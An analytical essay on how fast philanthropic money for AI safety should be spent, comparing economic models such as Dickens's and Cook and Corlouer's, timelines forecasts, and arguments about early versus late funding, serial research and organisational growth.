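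In the yearly version of the stock model, the funder should spend everything at once if the return r is no higher than the hazard h. If the return is higher, research already done should make up a share h/r of the total of that research and the remaining capital. A funder below that share should immediately spend enough to reach it, while one above it should spend nothing until investment growth brings the share down to h/r. After that, spending a share h of capital each year keeps the balance steady.

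Suppose the hazard is 10% and there is $100 of existing research and $100 of capital. At a 15% return, research should be two-thirds of the combined $200, so the funder spends $33 now and 10% of the remaining capital each year afterwards. At a 30% return, research should be one-third of the total, so the funder waits a little over two years until the capital reaches $200 and then spends 10% of it each year. The models therefore give the same long-run spending rate when the return is above the hazard, but different first steps, which may be most of the decision for a funder who expects AI within a decade.

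### When returns are not logarithmic

The cancellation in the flow model only works for a logarithm. Suppose marginal value in each period is inversely proportional to that period's spending raised to some exponent, which is 1 for the logarithm. With an exponent of 0.5, returns diminish more slowly and the benefit grows with the square root of spending, the pattern Wagner-Döbler found in young fields. With an exponent of 2, doubling a period's spending cuts marginal value to a quarter, and the benefit approaches a ceiling. The table gives the best amount to spend now when the chance of early arrival is still 50%.

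| Growth of savings | Exponent 0.5 | Logarithm | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | $67 | $59 |
| Twofold | $67 | $67 | $67 |
| Tenfold | $29 | $67 | $82 |

If savings grow tenfold, a funder whose returns diminish slowly saves most of the money, because a large budget in period two would still do a lot of good. A funder whose returns diminish quickly spends more now, because even small savings will give period two plenty of money. If savings don't grow, the funder with slowly diminishing returns saves less than the other, because a saved dollar is worth only 50 cents in expectation and this funder has less reason to even out spending between the periods. The columns are equal at twofold growth, where growth exactly makes up for the risk.

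Curvature therefore determines how strongly a funder should respond to a gap between the return and the hazard, but doesn't by itself determine whether to hurry. In Trammell's yearly formula with a 10% hazard and a 15% return, an exponent of 0.5 gives a spending rate of 5% and an exponent of 2 gives 12.5%. At a 5% return, the same exponents give 15% and 7.5%. At a 20% return with an exponent of 0.5, the formula gives zero and no best schedule exists, because spending more slowly is always better but never spending is the worst choice.

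This sensitivity is a problem because the data do not settle the exponent. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* reports a roughly cube-root relation between funding and papers, which would mean spending $47 now in the tenfold case, well below the logarithm's $67, though papers are a poor measure of how much safer AI becomes. The choice of curve matters most for a funder who expects very high returns on AI shares.

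### Other funders and partial losses

The hazard-rate rule assumes a single funder, or a group that acts as one. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* states this assumption and warns that other donors change the problem substantially. Suppose other people will spend $100 in each period of the flow example, provided that AI has not arrived. The funder should then spend $40 in period one at tenfold growth, $67 at twofold growth and everything if savings do not grow. The return matters again because tenfold growth in the funder's savings would not make total spending in period two tenfold larger.

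The amount that others spend also affects how much a compulsory spending rate would harm a funder. In Trammell's model of a patient and an impatient funder, a legal minimum can force the patient funder to spend early. If the patient funder holds only a tiny part of the total money, the rule is almost as bad for it as losing its whole budget. This result assumes that the patient funder is right to care so much about later years, but it shows how much a small donor's best schedule can differ from the best schedule for the field as a whole.

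Oddly, with logarithmic returns, a loss in the value of savings counts towards the hazard only if it is total. In the original flow example, AI makes savings useless half the time and the funder spends $67 now. If AI instead left the savings with a thousandth of their buying power, the funder would spend only $50, the same as with no AI risk, because a 99.9% loss acts like any other bad investment return and cancels out of the spending decision.

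A commenter on *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* raised a similar objection, that two chances of losing half the money should be about as bad as one chance of losing all of it. The author replied that the standard model treats a total loss as infinitely bad, and conceded that this is unrealistic. A rough check that capped how bad a total loss could be gave about the same spending schedule, though the author was not confident in it.

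Most of the oddity disappears if other funders will spend $100 in period two whatever happens to the funder's savings. That period then always has some research, and the funder should spend about $40 now whether AI destroys all of the savings' value or 99.9% of it. This assumption is more realistic for AI safety, where losing any one donor would not stop all the work.

### Research that gets cheaper

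A dollar may buy more research in period two than today, for example if AI can do some of the work. In the flow model this doesn't affect timing, because doubling the research that each later dollar buys adds 0.5 log 2 to the benefit however the funder divides the money. The best amount to spend in period one is still $67. Under this model, even a funder who expects AI research labour to be a thousand times cheaper than today's researchers would spend two-thirds of the money before that labour exists, which is hard to believe for most research.

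In the stock model, a fall in the price of research favours waiting, just as a higher investment return does. If each later dollar buys twice as much, the best amount to spend now falls from $11 to $5. A dollar saved now would then buy twenty times as much research later, so only the risk that transformative AI arrives early justifies buying any now.

But the improvement might depend on early research. Better tools and clearer questions make later work easier, and a field needs experienced people before it can train more. If each 1% increase in the research done by the end of period one makes every later dollar 1% more productive, the best amount to spend now rises from $11 to $40. This is a strong assumption, but even a weaker effect would give early work a value that the simple stock model leaves out.

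Cook and Corlouer's spending model includes a link of this kind, which can run in either direction. More research might make further research cheaper by letting people divide a problem into parts to work on at the same time. Or it might make further research more expensive, if the field comes to depend on a few hard problems that few people can solve and newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. Cook was unsure which effect is larger and set the link to zero by default. In their tests, the best spending schedule was faster with a strong link in either direction than with no link. They expected this when research gets cheaper but not when it gets more expensive, and they left the explanation for later work.

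### Which research fits which model?

The stock model best fits research whose results last and whose main benefit comes at one moment. A proof about how a training method behaves, or a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, is equally useful during the transition whether it was funded in 2026 or 2029. Later work can also replace earlier work.

The flow model fits work that must be done at a particular time to be useful. Testing this year's AI models for dangerous abilities helps the people who use them this year, and a larger testing budget in 2030 cannot protect them. Advice on a law loses most of its value after the vote. Each year there are new models to test and new laws to advise on, so diminishing returns start again.

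Many safety projects have features of both. A test of this year's model will soon be out of date, but the methods and the trained staff carry over. Cook and Corlouer model this by assuming that research loses value over time. They guess that between 1% and 30% of today's work on language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. They assume that research as a whole loses about 3% of its value a year, a half-life of 23 years, and that influence over AI developers has a half-life of only 2.8 years. On those guesses, technical research is close to a stock, while relationships with AI companies need constant spending to maintain.

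In the stock model, early spending doesn't become more attractive when research goes out of date quickly. If half of all early research is out of date by period two, the best amount to spend now drops from $11 to $5, because early work is then less useful if AI arrives late. In the extreme case where only the latest year's research counts when AI arrives, and nobody else pays for any, the best plan is again to spend a share of the remaining money equal to the hazard rate each year, because each year's budget matters only if AI arrives that year.

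The strongest reason to spread out spending on research that accumulates is to avoid duplication. When a budget multiplies within a year, several teams may pursue the same idea because none has seen the others' results. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and good supervisors are scarce in the short run. Returns therefore diminish with the speed of spending as well as with the total.

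Cook and Corlouer include both kinds. They assume that doubling a year's research spending increases the research added that year by only 23%. If that were true at every scale, spending $10 million a year for ten years would produce about five times as much research as spending $100 million in one year, before counting investment growth or research that goes out of date. The 23% figure is little more than a guess. Cook says he thought about each input for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer, and his range for this one is 7% to 52%.

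Even a milder penalty raises the best amount to spend now in the stock example from $11 to $52. Under this penalty, the research produced in each period grows with the square root of that period's spending, and $100 spent in one period still buys $100 worth of research. The benefit still depends on the accumulated total, and the chance of early arrival is still 50%. Saving everything would give the funder $1,000 in period two, but that would buy only $316 worth of research. Most of the case for waiting in the original example came from assuming that a field can absorb ten times the money at once without waste.

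Evidence about duplication across a whole field is scarce, because most studies look at individual researchers or laboratories. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* found that researchers with the same total funding produced more papers, of lower average quality, when the money came as more separate grants. Even a single researcher's returns therefore depend on how the funder divides the money. These studies are also easy to misread. When the US National Institutes of Health planned to limit the number of grants per scientist in 2017, it relied on graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes. Calling Bullshit's *Case study rule of 21 part 1*, from a course on misleading uses of data, points out that a curve can flatten on such a graph while returns per dollar are rising. For example, if output goes from 1 to 8 to 32 as funding goes from 1 to 2 to 4, the curve flattens but output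 per dollar rises from 1 to 4 to 8.

A stock model with limits on the speed of spending seems to describe most technical safety research best. The results accumulate and people need them at roughly the same time, so investment growth and cheaper research matter, contrary to the hazard-rate rule. But the field is small and short of experienced people, so a funder who saves for one large burst of spending should expect to waste part of it. AI research labour could ease that limit and make saving more attractive if many copies of a system can work on separate questions at once, although experiments that depend on one another's results would still take time.

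## How fast should money be spent when the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain?

The rule of spending the hazard rate assumes that the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, is the same every year. Few forecasters believe that. A typical forecast gives a low chance for the next year or two, a higher yearly chance for a while, and then a long tail of late dates. The two main published models of AI safety spending, from 2021 and 2022, start from forecasts of this shape. Their timelines (forecasts of when AI will arrive) and funding figures are out of date, but the reasons they reach very different answers are still relevant.

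Both models use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Someone whose median estimate is 30 years can therefore still find 300 years plausible. The distribution also implies that the expected remaining wait grows as time passes without transformative AI.

### A model that values leftover money

Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, treats all donors as one funder with a fixed amount of capital. Once a decade the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest in the market. If the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, AGI is friendly and the funder can spend the remaining money on whatever is worth buying in the new world. If not, everyone dies. The arrival date and the amount of research needed are both unknown, and the model gives each a log-normal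 distribution.

A good outcome is worth the logarithm of the remaining capital, and extinction is worth nothing. The funder therefore maximises the sum, over all decades in the next two centuries, of

chance that AGI arrives in that decade × chance that the research so far is enough × log(capital left)

Spending now raises the chance that the research is enough if AGI comes early. Waiting gives the funder more money for research and for the world after AGI. The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the investment return, and a median and a spread for each of the two unknowns. The best spending schedule depends heavily on the median arrival date.

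| Median arrival date | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% of capital a year for a decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | About 3% a year at its peak |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

With a median AGI date of 2050, from surveys of AI researchers, the funder starts spending at the peak rate within a few decades of that date and slows down afterwards if AGI still hasn't arrived. Dickens calls this a toy model and trusts it only to confirm that shorter timelines mean faster spending.

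A ceiling of 5% a year looks low for a funder who sees an even chance of AGI within a decade and expects extinction if the research isn't finished. Much of the explanation is how leftover money is valued, which is by its logarithm. Suppose the funder has $1 billion and a 50% chance of a good outcome. Halving the capital lowers its logarithm by 0.69. If money is counted in dollars, the logarithm of $1 billion is 20.7, and the funder should give up half the money to raise the chance of a good outcome by at least 1.7 percentage points. If money is counted in millions of dollars, the logarithm is only 6.9, and the increase has to be at least 5.6 points. The choice of unit is arbitrary, but it changes how bad extinction is compared with losing money, and so how fast the funder should spend.

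In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value and the funder aimed only to minimise the chance of extinction. The funder then spent a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions spent everything at once. Dickens thought this made the question trivial, since a funder who can use money only for safety research will obviously spend a lot on it.

One reader preferred the draft, arguing that if friendly AGI can prevent all later catastrophes, the future is so valuable that a donor's remaining capital hardly matters. On this view, the published model wrongly allows a slightly higher risk of extinction in return for more money. The reader also found it odd that the funder could pay only for safety research before AGI arrives but for anything afterwards, and suggested setting aside a separate safety fund and choosing only how fast to spend it. Dickens replied that the restriction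 made the model solvable, that nobody could be sure what the world after AGI would be like, and that the result pointed in the same direction even when leftover money had value. This reply is a fair defence of the direction, but not of the 3% or 5% figures. A funder who expects money to be nearly useless after AGI should spend considerably faster.

Dickens also applied the model to labour instead of money. In one example, the field has 1% of the labour it will probably need, recruiting and training increase that labour by 20% a year, and the median arrival date for AGI is 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to put all labour into recruiting and training until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour into research. Because 2050 is the median date, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives before that research begins. Dickens was unsure that the model handled labour correctly,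 and the example mostly shows how strongly a high assumed growth rate favours delay.

### A model of research and influence

Cook and Corlouer also imagine one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk, but this funder buys two things. Research is the ability to make AGI go well for someone with full control of the system. Influence is control over how companies develop AI, through personal contacts or policy, for example. With their default guesses, the yearly changes in money (M), research (R) and influence (I) are

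M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

x and y are yearly spending on research and influence. The return r starts at 20%, roughly the recent growth of money in the effective altruism movement (a community of donors who try to do the most good per dollar), and falls towards 8.5%, the historical return on US shares. Returns to a year's spending diminish for both research and influence, but faster for influence, where doubling the spending adds only 15% to the influence gained that year. The last terms in the research and influence equations are yearly losses as old work and old contacts stop being useful. Influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, so c falls. They guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and will eventually buy 2% as much.

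Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness. If AGI arrives, the chance of success rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder maximises the chance of success averaged over arrival dates, discounted by 2% a year for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Money left over when AGI arrives has no value.

A computer searches for the best spending schedule but may find only a good one. The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show the improvement over spending a constant 4% a year, split evenly between research and influence.

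| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

Two entries in the last row are ranges because the paper gives more than one figure for those cases. Its main advice was to spend at least 5% a year, and up to 35% in some cases. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

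A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, but slower spending if it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. Early spending on a hard problem moves the funder only along the flat bottom of the curve. A funder with decades available can let its money grow and reach the steep part later, but a funder with eight years has little to gain by waiting.

Cook and Corlouer also changed one input at a time.

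| Change | Effect on the best spending rate |
|---|---|
| Higher discount rate (5% instead of 2%) | Faster |
| Slower growth of money | Slower, but still faster than the money grows |
| Ten times as much money | Much faster |
| A tenth as much money | Slower, with more saving first |
| Returns that diminish less as yearly spending rises | Faster |
| Research is a poor substitute for influence | Faster, to build up influence |
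| A warning shortly before AGI arrives | Faster |

In this model, faster growth is a reason to spend more now, whereas in the simple stock model a higher return is a reason to wait. The returns to each year's spending diminish so quickly that a funder who expects to be much richer later has little use for extra savings and can afford to spend more now. Value also changes less than proportionally with the amount of money. Half the money gives 69% of the original value, and ten times the money gives 2.1 times the value.

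These results depend on guesses about some forty inputs. Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges and looked for spending schedules that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. These rates are well below most of those in the table, and they suit a funder who distrusts any one set of guesses. Cook warned that the test used few samples and that the rates would probably be higher without last-minute spending after a warning.

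### Why the two models disagree

When the median arrival date for transformative AI is about a decade away, Dickens has a funder spend 5% a year, while Cook and Corlouer have one spend 25–35%. If the hazard rate (the rate at which transformative AI arrives, given that it hasn't yet) were constant, an eight-year median would imply a hazard rate of about 9% a year. The spending rate would then also be about 9%, which lies between Dickens's figure and Cook and Corlouer's.

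The value of leftover money is probably the largest difference, because spending was much faster without it in Dickens's own draft. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that a funder might want money after AGI, but they leave this out of their objective. Cook has since written that capital most likely won't be useful then and that more aggressive donating makes sense.

The models also differ in how fast money can buy research. Dickens's funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so it loses nothing by waiting until AGI is near and then spending heavily. Cook and Corlouer's funder would waste most of a sudden burst of spending, so it has to start early. This helps explain why Cook and Corlouer's funder spends at least 5% a year even when the median arrival date is 2050, while Dickens's spends nothing in decades when AGI is very unlikely.

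Influence gets more expensive every year, which is another reason to spend sooner. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model spends about half its money on influence, which Dickens's model does not include.

### What the models imply with today's inputs

Forecasts now differ by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such AI arriving that year at somewhat under 50%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gives a 35–65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, on a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100.

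The shortest forecasts are contested. They assume no deliberate slowdown and rely heavily on an estimate that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence behind it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

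Cook and Corlouer's 2030 median was eight years away when they wrote, so the rates in that column, 25–35% a year, apply to a funder whose median is now about 2034. A median of 2050 is now 24 years away, which falls between their 2040 and 2050 columns and gives a rate between 5% and 18% a year. Neither model covers a median only one or two years away. With so little time, the practical limit on spending is how quickly a funder can find projects and pay them.

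The funding figures have changed at least as much. Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion, about an eighth of the money they counted in effective altruism. More than half of that total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Cook soon wanted to rerun the model with less money and shorter timelines, which push the spending rate in opposite directions.

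Since then, investments in AI companies have made some safety donors rich. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) discusses how hard it would be to spend tens of billions of dollars well on short timelines. In Cook and Corlouer's tests, having ten times as much money, less time, or faster investment growth each speeds up spending. Their model therefore suggests that most funders today should spend faster than the 2022 headline figures for medium timelines.

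But that result is hard to take literally. At 30% a year, a community with $40 billion would spend $12 billion in the first year, about twelve times Stein-Perlman's estimate of what safety nonprofits spend now. With an exponent of 0.3, twelve times the spending buys only about twice as much research. In the model, such wasteful spending is still optimal because the money has no other use, before or after AGI. A funder who could save the money for something else, or who doubts the field can absorb it at all, should spend more slowly.

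### Objections to Cook and Corlouer's model

Soon after the model was published, Trammell commented that he thought it was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, if AI developers and other actors don't react to the funder's choices. A donor who controls only part of the budget must also consider how other donors will respond, which makes the problem a game and much harder to solve. Cook replied that safety donors share a goal and so behave enough like one actor, and guessed that their work rarely changes what AI companies do. That guess is in tension with the model, because half of the spending is meant to buy influence over those companies.

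Trammell also found an error in how the model treats a period of warning before AGI. Cook and Corlouer expected last-minute research to be inefficient, so they lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 for that period. But a lower exponent slows research only if the spending figure is greater than 1, so the result depends on the unit of money. Suppose a funder spends $800 million a year on research. In millions, 800^0.3 is 7.4 and 800^0.05 is 1.4, so research slows sharply. In billions, 0.8^0.3 is 0.94 and 0.8^0.05 is 0.99, so research speeds up slightly.

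This error matters most for the estimated benefit of a warning. Cook and Corlouer had found that being able to spend 10% of the money in the final six months improved the outcome by 36%, and being able to spend 20% in the final year improved it by 56%. Cook replied that the main results assume no last-minute spending and count money in millions, a unit in which the error doesn't reverse the intended effect. His later test with random inputs used the same exponent before and after the warning, which avoids the problem. Even so, Trammell considered the model's mistakes large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable, and Cook had not yet checked all of them when he replied.

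In an alternative version of the model, the funder has a stock of capacity, which includes skills, people and trust as well as money, and uses it up in bursts of direct work. The heaviest spending comes after the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive, and another reader asked whether this was absurd enough to discredit the model. Cook and Corlouer attribute the result to capacity growing faster than the yearly chance of AGI falls. If capacity grows by 20% a year and the chance of arrival falls by 5%, a unit saved for a year is worth 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14 units used now, before counting other risks or diminishing returns.

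The shape of the forecast makes the result even less strange. Under a log-normal distribution with a median of 2040 and a 75% chance of arrival by 2060, the most likely single year is around 2027, when only about 13% of the probability has passed. Planning the greatest effort for that year would be odder than the model's result. The objection does expose a weakness in the forecast, though. The distribution starts at zero and gives AGI very little chance of arriving in the next few years, so the optimal rate of direct work in the model starts low. Cook and Corlouer admit that a forecast with more weight on those years would raise the initial rate.

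Other readers doubted that the field could use so much money. The model assumes an endless supply of projects, each slightly worse than the last, whereas funders might already be paying for everything that looks worthwhile. Much faster spending could also do harm, for instance by giving the community a reputation for waste. Cook and Corlouer accept that grantmakers were short of staff and good projects that could grow. They suggest that grants could relieve these shortages over time, but their model keeps the returns to spending fixed.

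They consider the model's biggest weakness to be that it ignores the research universities and companies would produce anyway. This hardly matters if there is little such research, but if there is a lot, the funder's own schedule makes little difference. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, so it leaves out the benefit of policy work that might slow AI development.

### Should funders plan for early or late arrival?

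A funder who is unsure when transformative AI will arrive could give early scenarios more weight than their probability alone justifies, because a late scenario leaves more time to act. It could also give them less weight, if too little time remains to do anything useful. Cook and Corlouer's model seldom supports giving them less weight. With a 2030 median arrival date, saving for late arrival was best only in unusual conditions, such as when the chance of success in 2022 was 0.1%, the other yearly risks were small, and research could largely replace influence. Betting on early arrival made sense even with a 2050 median if influence was essential and quickly becoming more expensive.

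Wrongly expecting medium timelines also does more harm than wrongly expecting short ones. In Cook's extension of the model, which measures the value of better forecasts, a funder that moved from near-certainty in medium timelines to short ones, and changed its spending to match, improved its results by 40%. Moving from short to medium timelines improved them by 20%.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a more general argument for focusing on early scenarios. If returns are logarithmic, extra work is worth less the more work has been done in total by the time AI arrives. Late scenarios will have many more years of work, probably by a richer world that takes the problem more seriously, while only people working today can help with early ones. He defines early as within 20 years and late as 20 to 70 years away, and multiplies three ratios, using guesses from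 researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median guess | Range of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival to chance of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to the early problem, compared with the late one | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work done by a late arrival to total work done by an early one | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival seemed much less likely. This figure is very uncertain, since the lowest guesses multiply to 0.12 and the highest to about 150.

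This calculation assumes that work today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a field 1% larger today remains 1% larger until AI arrives. An extra unit of work then adds as much to the chance of success on a late problem as on an early one of the same current size, so the comparison depends only on past work and probabilities. By the median guess, people had done about three times as much work on the late problem, so the ratio was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, and work on the late problem was about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two assumptions.

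Today's forecasts change the result. Even with a median forecast of 2050, arrival within 20 years is roughly as likely as arrival in the 50 years after that. If the two are equally likely and the other guesses stay the same, work on the early problem is 15 times as valuable under the first assumption and three times as valuable under the second. The other guesses are also old. If a late arrival would now bring only three times as much total work as an early one, the figure under the first assumption falls from 15 to 4.5, which still favours early scenarios.

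He also suspected that people avoid work on early scenarios because they would look foolish if AI didn't arrive soon, which is a poor reason when the bet was sensible. Such work does have a real drawback, since a field that seems to promise early arrival may lose credibility when nothing happens.

However, a funder can accept all of Cotton-Barratt's argument and still hold its money until 2032, because "within 20 years" leaves plenty of time to save. Forethought considers more specific dates, comparing scenarios in which AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It compares how much difference people could make in each scenario, which it calls leverage, but not how likely each scenario is.

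Forethought concedes that short timelines are more neglected and probably carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But preventing a takeover is worth only as much as the future that follows, and that future could still go badly. The note's two authors each estimated the chance of a very good future if no takeover happens. One gave these figures, each assuming the conditions above it hold.

| Condition for a very good future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
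|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls the world | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Those values develop well and can be acted on | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

The note gives 14% for the last product, but its factors multiply to 16%. The other author was much more pessimistic, with 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%, but also ranked 2035 highest. Very short timelines raise the risk that a few people seize power during a sudden burst of progress. Long timelines make it more likely that China leads in AI, which both authors expect would concentrate power more.

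Preventing a takeover in 2035 is therefore worth about 30–50% more than preventing one in 2027, so cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well achieve the larger cut. Funders probably can't, because building organisations and training researchers takes time. More time also lets resources grow. The effective altruism community's money and membership have grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply them by two to six. Forethought concludes that funders who want to prevent a takeover should plan for dates nearer 2035, and that work on other ways the future could go wrong should aim at even later ones.

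The figures are weak evidence. The authors call several of them illegible guesses, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the short scenario first. Funders also have to consider how likely each scenario is. If a funder thinks transformative AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035, and that preventing a takeover is worth 40% more in 2035, the later scenario deserves priority only if the funder's money can reduce risk at least 1.4 times as much there.

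Cotton-Barratt and Forethought disagree less than they seem to. Cotton-Barratt compares units of work, while Forethought doubts that a large sum of money can become useful work within a year or two. Cotton-Barratt also treats growth in the field as making each extra unit of work less valuable, while Forethought treats it as giving the community more resources to use. These effects can cancel under logarithmic returns, where adding $100 million to other people's $1 billion raises the chance of success by the same amount as adding $1 billion to other people's $10 billion. So if a funder's savings grow exactly as fast as the rest of the field, they do as much good later as they would have earlier. The funder gains from waiting only if its savings grow faster.

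Planning for AI to arrive in 2035 doesn't require saving all the money until then. Money that trains researchers in 2026 can help whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2035, while money saved until 2035 does nothing if AI arrives in 2027. Forethought makes the same point about direct work on short timelines, because that work builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. The case for saving is therefore strongest for the part of a large fortune that the field could not use well in the next year or two, and much weaker for money that could fund projects that are ready to start and whose results will last.

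## Which research has to be paid for early?

Saved money helps later only if it can still buy what the funder needs. Some research takes years whatever the budget, and some early spending makes later spending possible. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) is an early account of which work should come first. He writes about labour on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), but most of his reasoning applies to money too.

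Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find out later that policy mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that better tools would have made it easier. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

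Other kinds of work lose value if they are delayed. The earlier researchers discover that their field is heading in the wrong direction, the more they gain. Earlier training gives people more years of benefit. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thinks an early hour spent on it could well bring in a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also have what he calls serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before it. He would therefore begin with strategy, training, recruitment and flexible resources such as influence and money, and leave most direct research until later. He makes exceptions for research that shows whether a risk is real or gives the subject academic credibility, because it helps researchers choose the field's direction and helps the field grow.

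Ord was writing when surveyed experts put human-level AI about 25 to 35 years away. If less time remains, both sides of his argument weaken. Nearsightedness matters less because researchers can already study systems that resemble the ones they worry about. Growth matters less because it has less time to compound. A community that grows by 20% a year would be 237 times as large after thirty years if nothing stopped it, but only about four times as large after eight years and 1.7 times after three. On short forecasts, the better reasons to spend early are that some work has to happen in sequence and some projects have long lead times.

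### Research that goes step by step

Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, she says that deep theoretical problems often take several insights to solve, each hard to imagine without the one before. A hundred AI systems working in parallel might find the first insight sooner, but they would still need three or four more.

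Suppose a problem has four steps. Each step takes ten researcher-years of searching, which a team can share, plus a fixed six months to run an experiment and understand the result.

| Researchers | Time to finish | Researcher-years paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 years | 60 |
| 100 | 2.4 years | 240 |
| 1,000 | 2.04 years | 2,040 |

A funder who starts six years ahead can get the research done by paying for 60 researcher-years. One who starts three years ahead needs the larger team and pays four times as much. Tenfold investment growth would easily cover that higher cost, but with less than two years left, no budget is enough. The first step takes only 15 researcher-years at the slow pace, so a funder could also pay for that step now and save the rest of the money.

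Ord is less certain about serial depth than about his other reasons. The business examples he knows involve delays of a couple of years at most, and he is unsure how to weigh such delays against the risk of working on the wrong problem. A couple of years was short compared with the decades he expected, but is long on some of today's forecasts.

### Organisations and people

Manifund, a charitable funding platform, objects to MacAskill's advice to save partly because organisations take time to grow. A new organisation has to work out what to do, find a version of it that people want, and build trust among its staff and credibility with outsiders. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, jefftk (2025) reports the same difficulty from running a biosecurity project. He expects some of the best work to be limited by capacity rather than money, so he values early gifts that prepare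 organisations to use later ones.

Suppose an organisation can at most double its staff each year and still function. If it starts with five people in 2026, it can have 80 by 2030, but if it starts with five in 2029, it can have only ten by then. A late starter with plenty of money could hire people away from other organisations, but only if someone has already paid to build those organisations.

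Grantmakers have the same problem. Cotra wanted staff who could judge safety research on its technical merits, but hiring them was hard because her programme was still loosely defined. She suspects she would have handled one set of applications faster on her own. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually investigated a grant and then had to persuade up to four layers of managers. Cotra doubts that this process would suit a billion-dollar decision, so a foundation that plans to spend very quickly later needs to design a different process first. AI systems that could replace staff would ease these limits.

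Grants also train the people who receive them. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) argue in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that funders should therefore prefer a younger researcher to an equally good older one, who has fewer years left to use the new skills. A deadline weakens this argument. If people need the answers in five years, a researcher of 30 and one of 50 both have five years to contribute.

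### Stockpiles and public agreement

Cotra suggests doing now the work that very capable AI systems will be worst at. Her examples include stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. A commenter on Manifund's post adds pilot factories and trials of growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions.

Public agreement can take just as long. Cotra imagines a treaty in which the United States and China slow AI development and use AI labour to solve the problems AI creates. AI systems might help work out the terms, but people from both countries would still have to meet and ratify them. She thinks it takes years for such an idea to become familiar enough for decision-makers to consider it.

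If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, delaying a five-year project by two years lowers the chance of finishing it before AI arrives from 59% to 48%. Investing the money for those two years could pay for a larger project, but not for one that finishes sooner.

A project with a long lead time may still not be worth funding. Stockpiles cost money to store and eventually expire, and a funder who expects transformative AI in two years should probably choose a quicker project. Costs also vary widely. A few salaries can keep a treaty proposal in circulation for years, while factories and stockpiles could use up a large share of a funder's fortune.

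### Learning from early grants

Funders also learn what works from early grants. Manifund argues that donors who give more now can evaluate the results and adjust, and it doubts that moving quickly from small gifts to huge ones works well. It names the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as the classic case but offers no evidence about how her grants turned out.

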